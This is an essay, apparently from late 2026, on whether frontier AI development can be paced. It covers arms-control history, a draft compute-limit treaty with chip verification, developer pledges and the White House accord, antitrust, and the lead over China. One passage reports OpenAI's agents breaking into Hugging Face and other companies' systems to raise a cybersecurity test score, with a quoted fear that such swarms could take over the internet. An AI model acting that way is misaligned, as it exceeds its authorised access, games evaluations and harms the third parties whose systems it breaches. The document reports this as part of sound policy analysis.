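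During these same years, Gorbachev's government destroyed its missiles under inspection but violated the biological convention with a programme that nobody inspected. The government and its values were the same in both cases. The comparison is imperfect because missiles are easier to count than germs and Soviet officers often lied to Gorbachev about the biological work, but it is a good reason to put more weight on verification than on a rival's character.

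### The Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and cause cancer. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

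Berg's group had several advantages over Szilard. Its members were leaders in their field, they asked for a pause of months, and no war was approaching. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, and few companies yet had money at stake. But the restraint applied only to open science. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet weapons programme was by then trying to use the new genetics to make germs more dangerous. Today's AI developers differ greatly from Berg's colleagues because they have investors and paying customers.

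### What favoured restraint

Four conditions seem to have helped arms agreements: few parties, detectable violations, little to gain from cheating, and a shared view of the danger. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Case | Parties that mattered | Could others detect cheating? | Gain from cheating | Shared picture of the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Several laboratories | Yes, once someone published | Credit and funding | No | Failed |
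| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Two | Only with inspectors | Very large | Partly | Failed |
| Biological convention, 1972 | Two main ones | Hardly | Uncertain | Partly | Secretly broken |
| Test ban, 1963 | Three | Yes | Small | Yes | Kept |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Dozens of laboratories | Mostly | A few months' lead | Yes | Kept |

The difficulty of detecting cheating and the gain from it separate the successes from the failures better than the number of parties does, since the 1946 effort failed with few parties and the 1974 agreement was reached with many. Detection and gain also affect each other, because a country that could gain enormously by cheating will try harder to hide it, and its rivals will want more intrusive inspections.

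### A draft treaty for AI

A 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI, shows how well AI meets these conditions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it and try to bring in every other country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

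The limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and would be monitored, and below 10²² it would face no restrictions. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025.

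A proposed AI agreement would control chips, much as the plans of 1946 would have controlled uranium. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. Governments would track new chips from the factory and find existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At those sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones. They would need physical access at first, but might later rely on tamper-resistant devices built into the chips.

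This approach partly answers a difficulty raised in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors can count chips without such a test, but they cannot tell from the count how dangerous a model is, and the count becomes a weaker guide to that danger every year.

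### What falling training costs would do

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. The table applies this estimate to a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit. It assumes that each H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to train the model.

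| Years after the treaty | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 unmonitored H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 80 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

After a little over four years, a developer could train this model without permission. If AI-assisted research made the yearly fall ninefold, this would take about two years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

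The proposed treaty would restrict research as well as computing. It would ban work on more capable general AI and on methods that could defeat verification, while allowing narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The 1963 nuclear test ban illustrates why a limit on computing alone might achieve less than intended. Governments moved their tests underground, where the ban did not apply. If only computing were limited, AI developers would similarly move their effort into better algorithms.

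Research is much harder to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers, and are reassured by their estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That estimate is less reassuring now than it was in 2025, because AI leads some of the research itself. A few people with enough chips could do the work of many, and interviews would miss most of it. The draft was meant to stop progress before AI could automate such research. Scher and colleagues accept that once dangerous systems exist, governments must also control how people run them, which would require more invasive checks.

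### Objections to the draft

Detecting secret research is probably the hardest problem, but a country could also leave the treaty openly. The draft treaty lets existing chips keep running approved models, so a government that withdrew could start training at once. Destroying the chips and the chip factories might lengthen that government's path to superintelligence to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of current AI, and hope that strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty would be enough. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions but could go further, which would be extremely dangerous against a nuclear power.

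Critics also fear that the treaty would give governments new tools of repression, since officials would track researchers and control the largest computers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is far away would have to accept decades of surveillance to prevent it.

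The order of steps would be as awkward as it was in 1946. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, and they propose reaching the full treaty in smaller steps, starting with transparency. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Each country could therefore think the same freeze favours the other.

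The gain from cheating on an AI agreement may be greater than in any of the historical cases. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, while there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. A government would give up this advantage only if it were convinced that superintelligence would endanger its own country too.

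The United States and China have moved somewhat towards a shared view of the danger. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their leaders agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither step limits the development of AI. Public concern is also broad. An October poll found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, and people give reasons as different as jobs, electricity use and cyberattacks (quoted in josefely, 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

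### What history cannot show

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and five cases cover at most five of them. Anyone who picks cases knowing how they ended can also find conditions that fit. Other cases might suggest different lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists scholars who look instead to civil aviation, climate science or the physics laboratory CERN. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole early nuclear period as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved formed beliefs and made decisions, which is sounder than counting successes and failures.

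None of these technologies could improve itself, either. A bomb does not help physicists design the next one, so negotiators could spend years on a treaty and still be discussing much the same weapon at the end. The test-ban talks lasted nearly five years. If the cost of training an AI model of a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over five years, even without AI speeding up the research.

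## What AI developers have said and done

In the *OpenAI Charter* (2018), OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project if it came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that a race in the last stages of development would leave no time for safety precautions. The promise goes further than most later ones because OpenAI would have to help a rival win, while a company that only slows down could still win.

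OpenAI was vague about when it would help a rival. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, and gave as a typical condition that the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would judge for itself the rival's chance of success and whether the rival was safe enough to help. The rival must also be close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so OpenAI could nearly always argue that it was as close to AGI as anyone else.

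Nothing OpenAI did in 2026 suggests that it thinks the condition has been met. By September Karpf judged that Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the careful developer, was winning the race, but OpenAI kept releasing competing models and products. It could defend this by arguing that Anthropic is neither clearly ahead nor clearly safe, and plenty of critics would agree that Anthropic is not clearly safe. No outsider can invoke the clause, so it is more a statement of intent than a limit on what OpenAI may do.

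### Promises before 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to support safety research and share good practice. The forum gave rival companies a place to discuss safety, but its members did not agree to limit how fast they developed AI.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were voluntary but had stricter wording. Each company agreed to publish the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each company chose its own threshold and decided for itself whether it had crossed that threshold.

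Anthropic had already made a similar promise on its own. Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. According to Quartz (2026), the company explained the change as a response to a political climate that had come to value national competitiveness over precaution. This reason is coherent, since a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But the change also shows that a company can withdraw a promise of restraint when keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic's later promises are no harder to withdraw.

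### From June to September 2026

On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published *When AI builds itself*, in which Jack Clark and Marina Favaro asked for an option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most capable AI systems. Clark told CNN that his position was like driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic would not pause alone, because that would only change who was in the lead, but it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

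The pause Anthropic described would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic admitted that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) points out that the word "China" never appears in the company's analysis, although no worldwide pause could work without Beijing.

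That summer OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare.

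In late July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for American support in developing tools to pace AI. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Signing it did not commit anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

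Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay. He wrote that he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development and because OpenAI's agents had behaved at Hugging Face like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he believed that an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the danger.

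Amodei proposed three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The limits on speed depended on other companies and on government support, and Anthropic had not promised to slow down if a rival refused to take part.

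The other leading developers responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman also promised to admit evaluators and said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). None of the three named a maximum speed for his company's AI development.

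### President Trump and the White House accord

President Trump opposed the plan, and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Washington called it a hoax. The administration's main objection was that the United States might lose its lead over China. Trump expects AI to surpass the Industrial Revolution and has vowed not to "stifle" it.

On 29 September he nevertheless hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that they agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the commitments as voluntary,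 so a company that broke them would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord itself.

The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks thought the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety by signing it.

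On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for the accord. The six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. However, the auditors may start work before the standards exist, and none of the deadlines concerns how fast a company may improve its models.

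### Anthropic's steps in November

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, with five principles for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government testers or licensed outsiders could block training as well as release. Evaluators would work inside each company. Companies could not use a much more capable model to help improve its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, and they could not pass certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety.

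The company also took several steps alone, which Amodei called experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable, though staff may use it for safety work during that time. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards.

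| Statement | Main request or promise | Who made a commitment | If a rival does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Stop competing with a safe project close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI | No provision |
| Anthropic Institute, June 2026 | An option to slow or pause, with verification | Nobody; Anthropic stated an expectation | Anthropic continues |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | American support for tools to control the pace | Nobody | No provision |
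| Amodei, September | Evaluators, then common limits, then talks with authoritarian states | Anthropic, to evaluators only | Evaluators stay, but no limit on speed begins |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Six companies, voluntarily | No penalty in the accord |
| Amodei, November | A law with five parts, and voluntary delays meanwhile | Anthropic, to the delays | Anthropic can end its experiments |

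Anthropic had become less open to pausing since June, when it wanted the option of a temporary pause. Amodei wrote in his second essay that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that only slowing down is worth pursuing. He added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

### Has development slowed?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's first essay. The model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into a single scale, up from the previous record of 169, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, November 2026). The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain equalled roughly four months of progress at that rate. Epoch AI found that the new record beat the earlier trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly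 matched the record by 17 November.

These scores are strong evidence that the frontier had not slowed by mid-November, but much weaker evidence about whether it will slow later. Companies had probably done much of the work behind the November models before the September essay, so a decision made that month might not affect published scores until 2027.

The only measurable slowdown is Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks. At 14 points a year, the index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks, which is hard to notice when a single release can add five. The delay's effect may be even smaller because researchers can improve the data and methods for the next model while they wait to train it. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers the delay substantial in such a close race and said he would extend it if he was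 not satisfied with progress on safety by January.

The 14-day wait looks smaller. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits would then postpone this by 84 days, and he finds the offer so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes that nobody makes any progress during the waits, so 84 days is a generous estimate of the delay.

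Researchers who had to wait 14 days to use a new model could keep working with the previous one. If each new model made them 20% faster, the work they did during the wait would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so the wait would delay them by only 2.3 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by 15 days. If each new model doubled their speed, the delays would be 7 days and 45 days. A waiting period is therefore most effective when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when Amodei wants a limit, but even then a 14-day wait has little effect.

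Anthropic's spending plans point towards further growth. The company disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some of the computers will serve customers or run safety experiments, so the commitments are compatible with slower development of frontier models. But to meet them, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep rising quickly, and better models are its main way to achieve that.

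Of the two largest AI startups, Anthropic went public on 19 November and OpenAI postponed its offering. Anthropic raised $81 billion, the largest initial offering on record, after warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI's offering should wait until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched a range of products designed to make AI act more independently. While Altman was speaking at the launch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

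### What would count as a slowdown

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a signatory of the July statement, addressed the problem of measurement on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that better algorithms had driven recent gains in model capabilities more than increases in computing power had. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan still thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

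A cap on the size of training runs would be weak evidence of pacing by itself, because models can improve so much without larger runs. Fewer public releases wouldn't be enough either, because a company can keep improving models it uses only internally. Anthropic's release pause, for example, may protect the public from misuse without slowing the company's research at all.

Better evidence of a slowdown would be a fall in the growth of internal capabilities over several generations of models, confirmed by evaluators who can see unreleased systems. They would also need to know why growth fell, because a shortage of chips or good ideas might produce the same figures as a decision to hold back. Evaluators could separate these cases by recording when a company was ready to train a model and when it began. By that standard, Anthropic's postponed training run is a real but very small slowdown by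 one developer. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face breach was, by Altman's account, a response to an accident. Neither is evidence yet that frontier AI development as a whole is slowing.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law makes a binding agreement riskier than a vague one. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause in AI development could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

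Felstead illustrates this with a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its maker would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, and high if the companies make a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still stop another's work.

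The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also good evidence that competitors made an agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. The Supreme Court once refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding, although they argued that competition on price would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic risk differently, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

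Other forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) also considers joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, and worries that fear of antitrust action discourages even these. The simplest remedy would be for Congress to require developers to stop at certain levels of capability, because developers would then be obeying a law rather than conspiring.

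Altman was right that antitrust law does not prevent a company from acting alone. But it helps explain why the promises of 2026 are either unilateral or about audits, since an agreement to hire auditors restricts nobody's output. The executives might have broken the law by agreeing to a common speed limit, so the lack of one is not good evidence that they were insincere. They could still have published their own limits or stated exactly which law they wanted, but until Amodei's second essay none of the four had given much detail.

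### The lead over China

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allows. If they slow down more, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them. He says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead that size, and a one-year delay would use up all of it.

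The lead in publicly available models may be shorter. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December. On that measure, six weeks is nearly half the lead. But American companies have stronger unreleased models, so their lead in research is probably longer than their lead in products.

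The size of the lead over China limits a slowdown only if China does not slow down too. Amodei ranks possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a limit on self-improving AI harder still. He argues that each side would give up little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". Such a limit would still require inspection, and no Chinese developer had made an offer like his. In September, Berkowitz saw no comparable change of heart in China.

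### Sincerity, self-protection or cheap words

The executives may mean what they say and be waiting for one another. Amodei's requests fit this reading reasonably well. He wants evaluators to have access before anyone agrees on a speed limit, which is the right order if developers will hold back only when they can see their rivals doing the same. Moving senior researchers to safety work is also a real sacrifice.

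Others think the companies want rules that protect them from competitors. In September Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he wrote, their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had already broadly agreed by July on independent testing and on a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. Sacks objected that mandatory tests would create long queues and put the United States at a disadvantage against China. In reply, a commentary in Fortune (2026) compared AI to San Francisco's restaurants, thousands of which compete despite plenty of regulation.

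The details of Amodei's plan count against the charge of self-protection. His rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so small startups would be exempt. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company trying to protect itself would be more likely to ask for the opposite on both points. Even so, limiting the speed of AI development could preserve the current ranking of companies, and Anthropic was at or near the top when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a limit.

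A harsher view is that developers give up almost nothing by making these statements. Most of the statements commit nobody to slowing down, and Anthropic paused its releases three weeks after launching a record-breaking model. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the training delay. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to harm the company much, although share prices can move for many reasons on a single day, and some investors may have hoped that regulation would help Anthropic.

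On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, critics released a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. People who favour faster AI development also signed. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

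In his second essay, published 12 days later, Amodei answered the charge of racing, though he may not have been responding to the statement. He wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that rivals copy its good practices partly because they want to recruit the same people. He admitted that leading the field also speeds it up, that the company had made many mistakes, and that its example would still have some influence if it were not in front. But he maintained that it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

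Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is not worth it if even the best safety practices are inadequate. The admission about influence strengthens his criticism, because if a company in second place can also set an example, Anthropic needs another reason to stay first.

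Some critics want Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Häggström supports this position, called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), and thinks anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay doing so. Since June, Anthropic has answered that pausing alone would hand the lead to someone else. That would be a strong objection to stopping for good, but it is a weaker one to a temporary delay of more than six weeks, because by Amodei's own estimate of the lead over China, Anthropic could wait several months before a Chinese developer caught up. Its American rivals would pass it sooner, but their leaders have all publicly agreed that the frontier should slow down.
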